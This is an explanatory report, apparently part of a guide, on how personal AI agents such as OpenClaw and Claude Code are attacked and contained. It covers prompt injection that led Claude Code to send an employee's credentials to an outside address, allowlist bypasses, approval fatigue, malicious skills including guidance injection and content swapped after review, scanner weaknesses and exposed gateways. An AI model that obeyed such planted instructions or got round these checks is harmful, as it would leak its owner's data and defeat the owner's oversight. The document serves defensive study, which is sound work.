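Refusal also fails when a harmful request looks like normal work from the owner. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the employee's cloud login details to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network addresses Claude could access would have stopped it.

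### Lists of allowed commands

A list of allowed commands restricts which programs the assistant may start. The drawback for the owner is that any new kind of task stops until someone extends the list. An assistant that does odd jobs will need this often, though one that only sorts mail may never need it.

A list of allowed commands gives less protection than it appears to, because many ordinary programs can start other programs. Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 on a commercial assistant that fixes reported software bugs. Its developers had allowed a short list of commands, left out dangerous ones such as file deletion, and banned risky options on those they allowed. But the list included a file-search program and a text editor that both had little-known features for running other programs. The developers had banned one such option in the search program but missed another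 that did much the same. The testers could use these features to run any command.

An owner who lets an assistant run an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python, allows everything that code can do, including deleting files and sending them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which gives nearly the same access.

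OpenClaw lets owners restrict a program's arguments as well as its name, for example by allowing Python to run only one script. The restriction fails if the allowlist also contains a broader rule for the same program, because a command that doesn't fit the narrow rule can still match the broad one. A stricter check requires approval when a command contains code for an interpreter to run, but it is off by default and catches only the command forms it recognises.

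The check must also interpret each command exactly as the shell will. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* records a flaw in OpenClaw, fixed in version 2026.2.23, in which the check interpreted a command differently from the program that ran it.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can stop a command that a list would let through, as long as the owner reads and understands the prompt. In OpenClaw, the owner can allow a command once, always allow it, or refuse it. Since version 2026.8.1, "always" has covered only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. OpenClaw also tries to detect whether a script has changed since it was approved, and refuses to run it if it detects a change.

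If a command needs approval and nobody can answer the prompt, OpenClaw refuses it by default, so an overnight job stops at the first such command. Owners can have prompts sent to Telegram, Slack or iMessage, which helps during the day. An assistant that controls the screen might click the approval button itself. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from its screenshots and blocks its built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is pending, but these guards don't cover browser automation.

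The approval layer in the March study was fully automated. It combined a list of safe commands, a check of the command's apparent purpose, a library of risk patterns and a guard for operations outside the sandbox. Shan and colleagues left tests with real operators to future work, so the study measured how often the rules stopped a command, not how often an owner would have refused it. The layer also judged each command separately, so it could miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. With DeepSeek V3.2, it stopped only one of the 39 scenarios that had got past the model.

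The best evidence on how often people refuse dangerous commands comes from an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed only six that a tester had refused.

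Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an owner would. But they knew someone was evaluating them and probably understood shell commands better than many owners of a personal assistant. Anthropic's usage data is consistent with the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The fall from 17% to 5% is stronger evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they have seen too many.

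In IBM's test of the bug-fixing assistant, an owner started the work by tagging a bug report, and the developers treated that tag as consent to everything the assistant did afterwards. The testers hid their instructions in formatting that was invisible on the page but present in the text the model received, so even a careful reader could miss them.

OpenClaw's optional "auto" setting should reduce the number of prompts. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* explains that the reviewer model receives the command, its folder and other details, and is told to treat it all as untrusted. The owner can choose a stronger model for the reviewer than for the assistant. Anthropic's 89% may not apply to OpenClaw's reviewer. In tests by the safety firm Apollo Research, Anthropic's own check missed 12% of synthetic attacks designed to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

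### A separate user account

If the assistant has its own account without administrator rights, the operating system can keep it out of the owner's private files, even if the model follows an attacker's instructions and every command is approved. Eykholt and colleagues recommend such an account for any agent that runs code.

The assistant's account doesn't restrict network access, so a command can still send out anything it can read. It also doesn't protect a mailbox or website that the owner has signed in to from that account. The owner has to share each folder the assistant needs, and the assistant can't use the browser where the owner is already signed in. Many owners will probably share their whole documents folder, which removes much of the protection.

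### Containers and lighter sandboxes

A sandbox can restrict a program without giving it a separate account. Claude Code's sandbox uses features built into macOS and Linux. Commands inside it can read files but write only within the workspace, and by default they can't use the network. A command might therefore read a private key but not be able to send it anywhere directly. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut Claude Code's requests for approval by 84%.

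A container goes further by giving programs their own view of files, running processes and the network. It still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine, so a serious kernel flaw could let a program escape the container.

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the project's optional containers. By default, they have no network access and can't change their own system files. Commands run as an ordinary user and use a separate workspace unless the owner grants access to the real one. OpenClaw also won't connect well-known folders of login keys to the container. According to the page, the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

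The gateway always stays outside the sandbox, along with its chat connections and credentials. An owner can also let selected commands run outside it. The "non-main" setting confines group chats but leaves the owner's main session on the host. The half-hourly Proactive check uses that session, so anything it runs would also be outside the sandbox. Confining the check requires the "all" setting.

These limits interfere with ordinary work. Skills don't receive the access keys the owner has set on the host, and the standard container lacks Node, a program some skills need. To install software from inside the container, the owner has to allow network access, make the system files writable and run as administrator, which turns off three of the defaults. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing in general as safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs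 configuring.

A badly configured container gives little protection. Eykholt and colleagues broke into the containers of two commercial products in 2025. In the first, they connected from the container to their own server and found they could access copies of customers' code. In the second, the container had unrestricted outbound access and held security certificates and details of internal services. Its storage also kept data from earlier runs, so one user could have found another's files.

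### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an attacker who takes full control of it still has to break through another layer to reach the host. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, because it doesn't expect typical users to judge shell commands. Code inside the virtual machine can access the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder, while login credentials stay on the host. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

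Whatever the user shares is still exposed, and so is every service the machine is allowed to contact. Anthropic has fixed a flaw that let an attacker use hidden instructions to upload files through an approved address to the attacker's own Anthropic account.

Virtual machines are also slower to start. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside one, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. Security software on the host can't observe what happens inside the virtual machine, which is a problem for companies that have to monitor their computers.

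### A separate computer

Running the assistant on a second computer keeps it away from everything stored on the first, unless the owner links the two. The assistant can still reach any accounts the owner signs in to on the second computer. Gavriel Cohen, who wrote NanoClaw, had been running OpenClaw on a dedicated Mac mini, where it could still reach Cohen's browser profile and social media accounts, according to *What if the answer to AI agent security isn’t better patches*, which draws on an interview in The Register. The assistant can also reach other devices on the home network unless the owner separates them.

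OpenClaw can run commands on a different machine from the gateway. It copies the workspace there once and doesn't automatically copy changes back. If the owner edits a file locally, the assistant keeps using the old copy until the owner rebuilds the remote workspace. OpenClaw's "cloud workers" use a rented machine that OpenClaw discards afterwards. The machine holds no permanent passwords, and its temporary credentials expire after ten minutes.

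### Isolation by default

NanoClaw and NVIDIA's NemoClaw isolate the assistant from the start. NanoClaw creates a new container each time an agent runs and destroys it afterwards. Cohen explains in *Don't trust AI agents* (2026) that the agent sees only the folders the owner has connected, and that NanoClaw stores the list of permitted folders where the agent can't change it. NanoClaw can also run inside small virtual machines, which add a second barrier.

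Cohen's criticism that OpenClaw puts all its agents in one container is out of date, because by July 2026 OpenClaw's documentation gave one container per agent as the default. Cohen also argues that a person can review NanoClaw's roughly 3,000 lines of code in an afternoon, whereas OpenClaw has about 400,000. But NanoClaw's count leaves out Anthropic's agent software, which it relies on heavily. NanoClaw's containers protect the rest of the machine, but they don't keep false statements out of memory, so the MemGhost emails still worked on it.

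NemoClaw puts OpenClaw or another supported assistant in a sandbox and controls the network much more closely. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, the sandbox blocks every outside address not on a list, and most entries also name the programs that may use the address. For example, the code-sharing program Git may contact GitHub while other programs may not. NemoClaw identifies a program by its location on disk and a fingerprint of its contents, so replacing the program's file doesn't help an attacker. It also keeps the access keys for model providers outside the sandbox, so commands run inside it can't read them.

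When the assistant tries to contact an address that isn't on the list, NemoClaw blocks it and asks the owner for approval. An approved address stays open until the owner rebuilds the sandbox, so one careless approval can have a lasting effect. Owners who find these requests tiresome can choose the "Personal" tier, which lets any program contact almost any address through the two standard web ports. The controls on files, processes and managed credentials stay on, but a command could send anything it can read in the sandbox to a stranger's server. NVIDIA recommends this tier only for trusted prompts and data, which rules out an assistant that reads mail from strangers.

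## Add-on skills written by strangers

An owner who wants the assistant to file invoices can explain the job in the chat or install a skill in which someone else has already explained it. According to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026), most owners find skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue. Installing a skill lets a stranger write some of the assistant's instructions and supply programs for it to run.

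### What a skill contains

A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md. The file starts with the skill's name, a short description and a list of what the skill requires, such as an access key for an online service. The rest is instructions for the model. According to OpenClaw's *Skill format*, authors can add almost any other files, up to 50 megabytes in total, so a skill can include scripts and finished programs.

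As of May 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, according to OpenClaw. ClawHub runs automated checks on each new version, and the assistant's owner installs the skill with one command. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, the same command also accepts skills from code repositories and local folders, which ClawHub's checks don't cover.

Attackers have long hidden malware in components that people install on purpose, a method called a supply-chain attack. A skill gives them more ways to do harm than an ordinary app does. A phone's operating system limits what an app can do, and the app's text has no effect on other apps. A skill's text enters the model's context, where it can change how the assistant uses the owner's mail, files and accounts. The skill's code runs with the assistant's access, and in CIK-Bench most models ran such code without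 reading it. A sandbox limits what the code can reach, but the text can still change how the assistant uses tools outside the sandbox, such as mail.

### Malware, instructions and fake setup steps

The most direct attack puts malware in the skill's code, which then steals passwords or files when the assistant runs it.

A skill can also do harm without containing any code, by instructing the assistant to steal data with its normal tools. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the assistant to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation.

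In the third method, the attacker writes on the skill's page that the skill won't work until the owner installs another program, which is the malware. The skill itself may contain nothing that a virus scanner would recognise. This has been by far the most common method on ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and 607 of them (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. An assistant with a shell may follow the setup steps itself, so the attack can work even if the owner never reads the page.

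### What researchers have counted

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks, describes an early demonstration dated 26 January. Security researchers published a skill containing a hidden malicious prompt that could run any code on the user's machine. The skill got more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researchers had exploited flaws in the skill catalogue's programming interface to make it look trustworthy. MITRE records no victims. Cisco's AI security team tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data out, according to TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?*. Each case involves only one skill, so neither shows how common such skills are.

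Criminals were already using the same method. The firm Koi Security audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. It named the campaign ClawHavoc and, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), later raised the count to 824 as the catalogue grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites another team's count of at least 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February. Twelve accounts had published all of them, and one of those accounts had published 677.

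The most complete count of malicious skills comes from *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which examined all 66,157 skills in a 20 April snapshot of ClawHub. Automated analysis flagged 2,473 of them, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious after running the skills and reviewing the evidence by hand. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled "malicious" or "suspicious".

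In June, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Unit 42, reported five harmful skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. Two were presented as tools for the trading site TradingView and led to a program that steals passwords from Macs. ClawHub's audit had given one of these a "Pass". The third hid an older Mac password stealer in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The fourth, billed as a financial adviser, gave links that earned its publisher a commission, and the fifth had assistants pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

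In November, the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious skills that posed as utilities. The skills installed password stealers, cryptocurrency miners, and other malware (Pogorelec, 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*).

| Counted by | Period in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious skills found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in MITRE's record | January | 1, their own | 1 |
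| Cisco | Not stated | 1 | 1 |
| Koi Security | First audit, February | 2,857 | 341 |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | April | 66,157 | 627 |
| Unit 42 | February to May | Not stated | 5 that ClawHub hadn't blocked |
| Acronis | Reported in November | Not stated | More than 575 |

The share of malicious skills was 12% in Koi's audit and 0.9% in the April snapshot. By then ClawHub had removed many malicious skills and its catalogue had grown more than twentyfold, but the two studies also used different methods. The Acronis figure comes without a total, so we can't tell from it whether the share has risen or fallen since.

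Duplicates inflate some counts of malicious skills. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from *MalSkillBench*'s 703 skills, which left 193, and could confirm only 148 of those as malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed cases but counts a skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name.

### Published skills and infected machines

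These counts of skills don't show how many computers the skills infected, and neither do download figures. In August, the firm Zenity Labs linked one family of malicious skills to 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. But the attackers had cloned ordinary skills and added the malicious code later, so some people may have downloaded only a harmless version.

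Attackers can also fake popularity. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how the ClawHavoc publishers inflated their download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. The reports above don't count infections, which would require evidence from owners' computers or the attackers' servers.

### Harmful steps presented as good practice

*Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to steer the model without giving it an obviously bad order. Some OpenClaw skills include a hook, a small piece of code that runs when the assistant starts and can add text files to the context before the owner has typed anything. An attacker can use such a file to describe a harmful step as routine good practice, which the paper calls guidance injection. The file might say that the folders holding a programming project's history are temporary clutter. If the owner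 asks the assistant weeks later to free up disk space, it could then delete the history of every project.

Liu and colleagues wrote 26 such skills with the help of Claude Sonnet, revising each one until a simulated security reviewer judged it harmless. Ten were meant to make the assistant run harmful commands, eight to make it recommend unsafe settings or practices, and eight to make it insert advertising or similar content into its answers. The researchers installed them in OpenClaw 2026.3.12, with default settings, on a computer set up to look like a software developer's, with fake passwords and keys. They tested each skill on six models with two vague requests, such as to speed something up, for a total of 312 runs.

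Attacks succeeded in 16.0% to 64.2% of runs, depending on the model. When the assistant took a harmful action, it usually did so without asking. DeepSeek V3.2 was the most vulnerable and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most resistant. But Gemini was among the weakest of the same six models in Shan and colleagues' tests of dangerous commands, so a model's result on one kind of attack doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

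An unwanted advertisement counted as a successful attack, so the 64.2% is not the share of runs in which the assistant did serious damage. Liu and colleagues ran the requests without the planted guidance on only one model, the older DeepSeek-V3. Some of its answers still counted as successful attacks, including half of those in the category for lasting changes to the system. Some of the successes on the other models might therefore have happened without the malicious skill.

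Hooks have legitimate uses. Liu and colleagues found 134 popular ClawHub skills that used them, including one with 221,000 downloads that adapts the assistant to its owner's habits. The researchers suggest giving the model only structured facts about a skill, such as the names of its tools, and keeping the free text for human readers. This would stop guidance injection, but the model would lose most of what makes a skill useful.

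### What ClawHub does now

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal in February 2026, after the first malicious campaigns. In June it added SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA, and a "Skill Card" that shows owners a skill's publisher and capabilities.

The late-November version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, A.I.G (Tencent's scanner) and a final review by ClawScan, ClawHub's own system. An earlier version also listed VirusTotal. ClawScan uses a language model to judge whether a skill's powers fit its stated purpose and whether the author has disclosed them. For example, a skill that posts to social media needs access to the owner's account, so having that access doesn't by itself make it malicious. The owner sees a status (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) and a separate risk level for how much the skill could affect. OpenClaw warns that the audits are "not a guarantee".

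Signed-in users can report a skill, and ClawHub can hide it or ban its publisher. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, some bans can follow automatically if a publisher's record doesn't improve after a warning.

ClawHub's scanners rarely agree, so it needs ClawScan to make the final decision. OpenClaw published results for 67,453 skills in June, when the scanners were VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of fixed rules. In 81.9% of the positive findings, only one scanner had flagged the skill, and all three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases. ClawScan rated 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14, although SkillSpector had flagged nearly half of the catalogue. This comparison somewhat favours VirusTotal because ClawScan received the scanners' results as input.

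### How well scanners work

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some scanners use only fixed rules, and others also use a language model.

| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's fixed rules | None | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| SkillSpector | None | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
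| A.I.G | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

The test didn't include ClawScan, so it doesn't measure ClawHub's final verdict. Scores tended to be lower on skills from real catalogues than on ones researchers wrote for testing.

Even skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which has the best balance in the table, would produce mostly false alarms in a real catalogue. Suppose 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious, close to the share in the April snapshot. The scanner would catch 93 of the 100 malicious skills but also block about 624 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 13% of the blocked skills would be malicious. In ClawHub's own audit reports, which Yang and colleagues collected, SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of all skills. Owners who see that many warnings may well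 start to ignore them, as people do with approval prompts.

Many false alarms come from ordinary behaviour. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill because the skill logs in by sending an access key back to the service that issued it. Other studies found even more false alarms with Cisco's scanner. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills with its default settings and 40 of 60 with a language model.

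Scanning with A.I.G and GPT-5.4 cost about 55 cents per skill. That is a small expense for one owner but a noticeable one for a catalogue: scanning the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected would cost around $47,000. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 was more accurate and cost about a tenth of a cent per skill.

### Harm written in plain language

Fixed rules match known patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a file, so an attacker can evade them by writing the same request in ordinary English. On a set of skills whose harmful content was mostly in plain language, the rule-based version of Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% and SkillSpector's caught 11.8%. Adding the language model Qwen3.6 raised those rates to 96.8% and 64.5%, respectively.

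Language models can interpret such instructions but often misjudge them. In 151 of the 177 cases where skill-vetter missed a malicious skill, it had detected the problem but dismissed it. The same was true of 324 of A.I.G's 412 misses. This suggests that better scanner instructions could help. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions, its accuracy improved in eight of nine settings.

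Guidance injection is harder to catch because it reads like sound technical advice. Of Liu and colleagues' 26 skills, a rule-based scanner flagged one, a general filter for language-model input flagged none, and a combination of rules and a Claude model flagged one. A commercial service gave the ten most dangerous skills an average risk score of 19.75 out of 100, while an official skill that openly changes the system scored 100. These skills had already passed a simulated reviewer, so scanners would probably do better against less careful attackers.

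Another approach is to run the skill in a decoy environment and watch what it does. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that this caught 96.12% of harmful skills in one benchmark. Cisco's scanner, when used with a language model, caught 97.03% but flagged 53.68% of the harmless skills, while the decoy method rarely rejected harmless ones. A decoy test can only reveal the harm if it includes a request that triggers it. For example, the skill that deletes project histories would look harmless until someone asked for more disk space.

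### Changes after the review

When a marketplace checks a skill before listing it, the check covers only what the skill contains at that moment. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) recounts a demonstration from June in which a security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces. The skill told the assistant to fetch further instructions from a web address. After the skill had passed every check, the firm changed the content at that address. The skill's own files stayed the same, so scanning them again would have found nothing new.

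The commission-earning skill that Unit 42 found worked in a similar way, fetching a new list of products and links each time the owner used it. Unit 42 recommends comparing the addresses a skill contacts with those in its documentation. This can expose a hidden connection, but a skill whose documentation lists the attacker's address would pass.

### Names, signatures and permissions

Publishers are harder to hold responsible when their identities aren't verified, and as of spring 2026 no skill marketplace tied skills to a verified identity, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. The twelve ClawHavoc accounts looked like any other new publishers. ClawHub now requires a package's name to match the account that publishes it, so a stranger can't publish under an existing publisher's name. The rule shows which account released a package, but not who controls that account. In a campaign against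 Claude Code users that began in July, an attacker used a stolen login to put malware into 20 real developers' repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

A digital signature or fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a file since its release. GitLab's April advisory *ClawHub package downloads are not enforced with integrity verification* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without such a check. But a signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, and it covers only the file that carries it. The attacker who targeted Claude Code users included a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file from the same folder. In late November, one of the attacker's skills was still on the site skills.sh and had passed three audits.

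ClawHub also compares the access keys and programs that a skill declares with those its code uses, and flags any mismatch. The declaration helps reviewers and owners, but it doesn't restrict the skill once it runs. *ClawdPwned* proposes permission lists for skills and a confirmation for each action. If the software enforced such a list, a weather skill couldn't read the owner's login keys. A mail skill would still need access to the inbox, though, and its text could include instructions for the model to forward the messages.

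## Flaws in the assistant's own software

OpenClaw also has ordinary software bugs, some of which let an attacker take over an assistant without tricking the model. The attacker sends commands directly to the gateway. Training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't help, because the commands seem to come from the owner.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported security problems with OpenClaw using CWE, a standard list of software weaknesses. Access faults, such as weak logins and permissions that weren't enforced, made up 35.3% of the weaknesses, a category called exposure made up 18.4%, and injection made up 16.7%. One user who had connected the assistant to Discord and Telegram found it sending messages on Instagram as well. These figures cover only problems that people noticed and reported, so they exclude successful injections that nobody spotted.

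### Control panels open to the internet

The gateway has a control panel, a web page where the owner can talk to the assistant and change its settings. By default, only programs on the same computer can open it. To use it from elsewhere, the owner can set up an encrypted tunnel, as the project recommends, or make the gateway accept connections from the whole network. On a rented server with a public address, the second option lets anyone on the internet find the panel. If there is also no working login, anyone can use the assistant.

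MITRE records that on 25 January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of these panels on the public internet, where outsiders could use them to access credentials and run commands. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that many users were still exposing them.

Several groups have since tried to count the panels. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for pages with the panel's title. SecurityScorecard ran its own scans, which SiliconANGLE (2026) and Techzine reported. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, repeats a much larger figure from other sources.

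| Date in 2026 | What was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" | 21,639 | Censys |
| Reported 9 February | Internet addresses with an exposed panel, in 76 countries | 28,663 | SiliconANGLE |
| Not stated | Page titles at first | 24,034 | Techzine |
| Not stated | Site icons later in the same investigation | 40,214, of which 23,505 showed an active panel | Techzine |
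| Reported in August | Internet-facing installations, method not stated | About 500,000 | *ASTELD* |

The counts depend heavily on the method. Techzine describes the rise from 24,034 to 40,214 as growth during the investigation, but SecurityScorecard had also switched from page titles to site icons. Censys searched only for the project's two older names, so it would have missed any panel that already carried the name OpenClaw, which Steinberger had adopted the day before. Penligent, a security vendor, points out that one address can host several services and that a service can move between addresses, so counting addresses does not give the number of owners.

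A scan can find what looks like an OpenClaw panel at an address, but that doesn't mean a stranger can get in. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, most of the panels in the Censys count still required an access token, a long secret that works like a password. A scan can't show whether anyone has broken in, or whether the assistant behind the panel has access to anything valuable. Scans also miss most home computers, because home routers normally block connections from outside. In SecurityScorecard's results, 45% of the installations ran on Alibaba Cloud, so the figures probably describe rented servers better than laptops.

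The sources also disagree about who is to blame. SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw listened on every network connection by default, whereas Censys found that it listened only locally. Both may be right about different installations. OpenClaw's *Security* says that access is local-only by default on a regular computer, but that the project's container images accept connections from the wider network. It tells owners to require a login in that case. People who rent servers often install software as containers, so many of them may have exposed the panel without choosing to.

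Other programs an assistant depends on can have the same problem. In August 2026, NemoClaw had a fault that made a local model server listen on more network interfaces than it should have. Anyone who can reach such a server can at least use the owner's hardware to run the model.

### A web page that could take the gateway's token

In late January, researchers at the firm DepthFirst discovered a flaw that put owners at risk even if they kept the gateway local, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). The control panel runs in the owner's browser and uses an access token to prove to the gateway that it may send commands. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that the panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it and connected to that address without requesting confirmation.

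An attacker could therefore prepare a link that named the attacker's own server. If the owner followed the link, or visited a web page that opened it, the panel connected to that server and sent it the token. The real gateway accepted connections only from its own computer, but the attacker's page could reach it through the owner's browser, which ran on that computer. With the token, the attacker could then control the assistant and run programs on the machine.

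SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The flaw affected every version before 2026.1.29, which fixed it. By 3 February, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) had described how to find affected panels with an internet scan. Attackers could also use the flaw against gateways that no such scan can detect.

### How many faults people have found

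Developers announce a fault in an advisory, a notice that normally gives the affected versions and the fix. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 OpenClaw advisories from 31 January to 15 April. OpenClaw reported on its blog a total of 535 published advisories by the end of April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 by 15 May. If the first and last figures count the same thing, the rate of new advisories fell from about six a day to about four. That fits OpenClaw's statement that it was receiving fewer reports, although four a day is still a lot for any project.

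These totals depend on which list is used. *ASTELD* cites public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories in the five months after OpenClaw became popular, and a little over ten entries in CVE, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. Comparing OpenClaw's total on one list with a rival's total on another would therefore mean little.

The gateway's network connection had the most advisories in the April count, with 121, including seven rated critical and 47 rated high. The code that receives messages from chat apps had 119, and the code that decides whether a command may run had 77. Many of the faults came from checks that relied on the exact wording of a command or name, or from permission decisions scattered across the software.

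Most reports never became advisories. Between 10 January and 30 April, OpenClaw received 1,309 reports and closed 746 of them as invalid. Of 109 reports labelled critical, it published 14 and rejected 95. Steinberger complains that many reporters wanted credit for a frightening discovery when they had only found that the assistant can run commands, which it is meant to do. The maintainers were judging reports about their own software, and the rejection rate depends on what they count as a vulnerability, so it isn't independent evidence that the reports were worthless.

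### One trusted owner per gateway

OpenClaw is designed for one trusted owner per gateway, or for a team whose members all trust one another. According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message an assistant shares its power to use tools. Anyone who logs in to the gateway counts as a trusted operator. The software uses conversation labels to route messages, but these labels don't stop one user from reading another's chats. By default, an assistant running outside a sandbox can read and search every session on the gateway.

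People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate computers. A couple could share a gateway if both are happy for the assistant to show either of them everything, but a landlord and a tenant shouldn't.

OpenClaw's maintainers accept a report if it shows that an attacker can get past a login, a permission rule or the sandbox. They normally close reports that show only that injected text fooled the model, or that assume hostile people share a gateway. The project's security policy also puts public internet exposure out of scope. Under these rules, the thousands of open panels aren't vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. HiddenLayer's web-page attack might not count as one either, since the default settings allow any command.

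The maintainers did accept a fault described in OSV (2026). Before version 2026.4.23, the model could use a gateway tool to change settings that should have been off limits. The tool had a list of forbidden changes, which the fix replaced with a short list of permitted ones. The maintainers rated the fault high severity because they don't treat the model as trusted, and this check was supposed to separate the model's powers from the owner's. The fix covers only that tool. As the IBM researchers pointed out, an assistant with unrestricted shell access can also change its own settings through the shell.

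The maintainers have good reason to limit what counts as a vulnerability, because owners install OpenClaw to act on their messages and no patch can remove that risk. They are also candid that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." But the advisories don't measure this risk, so an owner who sees that every known vulnerability has a fix could easily conclude that a malicious email is no longer a threat.

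### The Trail of Bits audit

In 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw's code as part of Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI to find and fix faults in widely used open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 fixes across 19 projects in its first week. For OpenClaw, the auditors used OpenAI's Codex to search for faults, and the firm's experts then reviewed its findings.

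ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's September announcement, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, and none was critical. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support release for owners who want fixes without constant new features.

The faults followed a few patterns. In one, a permission got lost as a request passed through several steps. Steinberger explained an earlier example in the Hacker News discussion *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*, started by kykeonaut. When someone approves a new device, the gateway should check that this person is allowed to grant the access the device requests. The developers had fixed this check on one route. But a second route, through a chat command, called the same code without passing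 along the person's permissions, and the code treated the missing information as approval. An attacker who already had some access to the gateway could use this flaw to gain more.

Another pattern of flaws arose when the software had several names for the same thing. For example, an owner might block a contact's phone number when that contact can also send messages under a username. If the software compares only the text of the names, the contact can get around the block by using the username.

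What the assistant used sometimes differed from what had been checked. For example, a script might change after the owner approves it but before it runs. OpenClaw now checks for such changes, but according to its documentation, it can't do so precisely for some commands, including chained ones.

The auditors also found access that continued after the owner had withdrawn it. An assistant can work on a task for hours, and if the software checks permission only at the start, a person who has since lost access may keep directing the work until it ends. Checking permission again at each step fixes this.

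It's encouraging that the auditors found no critical flaws, given that the project had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April. But they may not have looked in the same places as the earlier researchers, and any audit can miss flaws. OpenAI also supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, so the programme wasn't wholly independent of the project. OpenClaw changes so fast that some of the code the auditors read has probably been replaced.

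### Version 2.0 and its defaults

OpenClaw 2.0, formally 2026.8.1, addressed several of these patterns. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, an approval now applies only to the command, session and person it was meant for. Removing or re-pairing a device cancels its old access. The sandbox, browser tool and plugin installer also recheck that what they are about to use is what the owner allowed.

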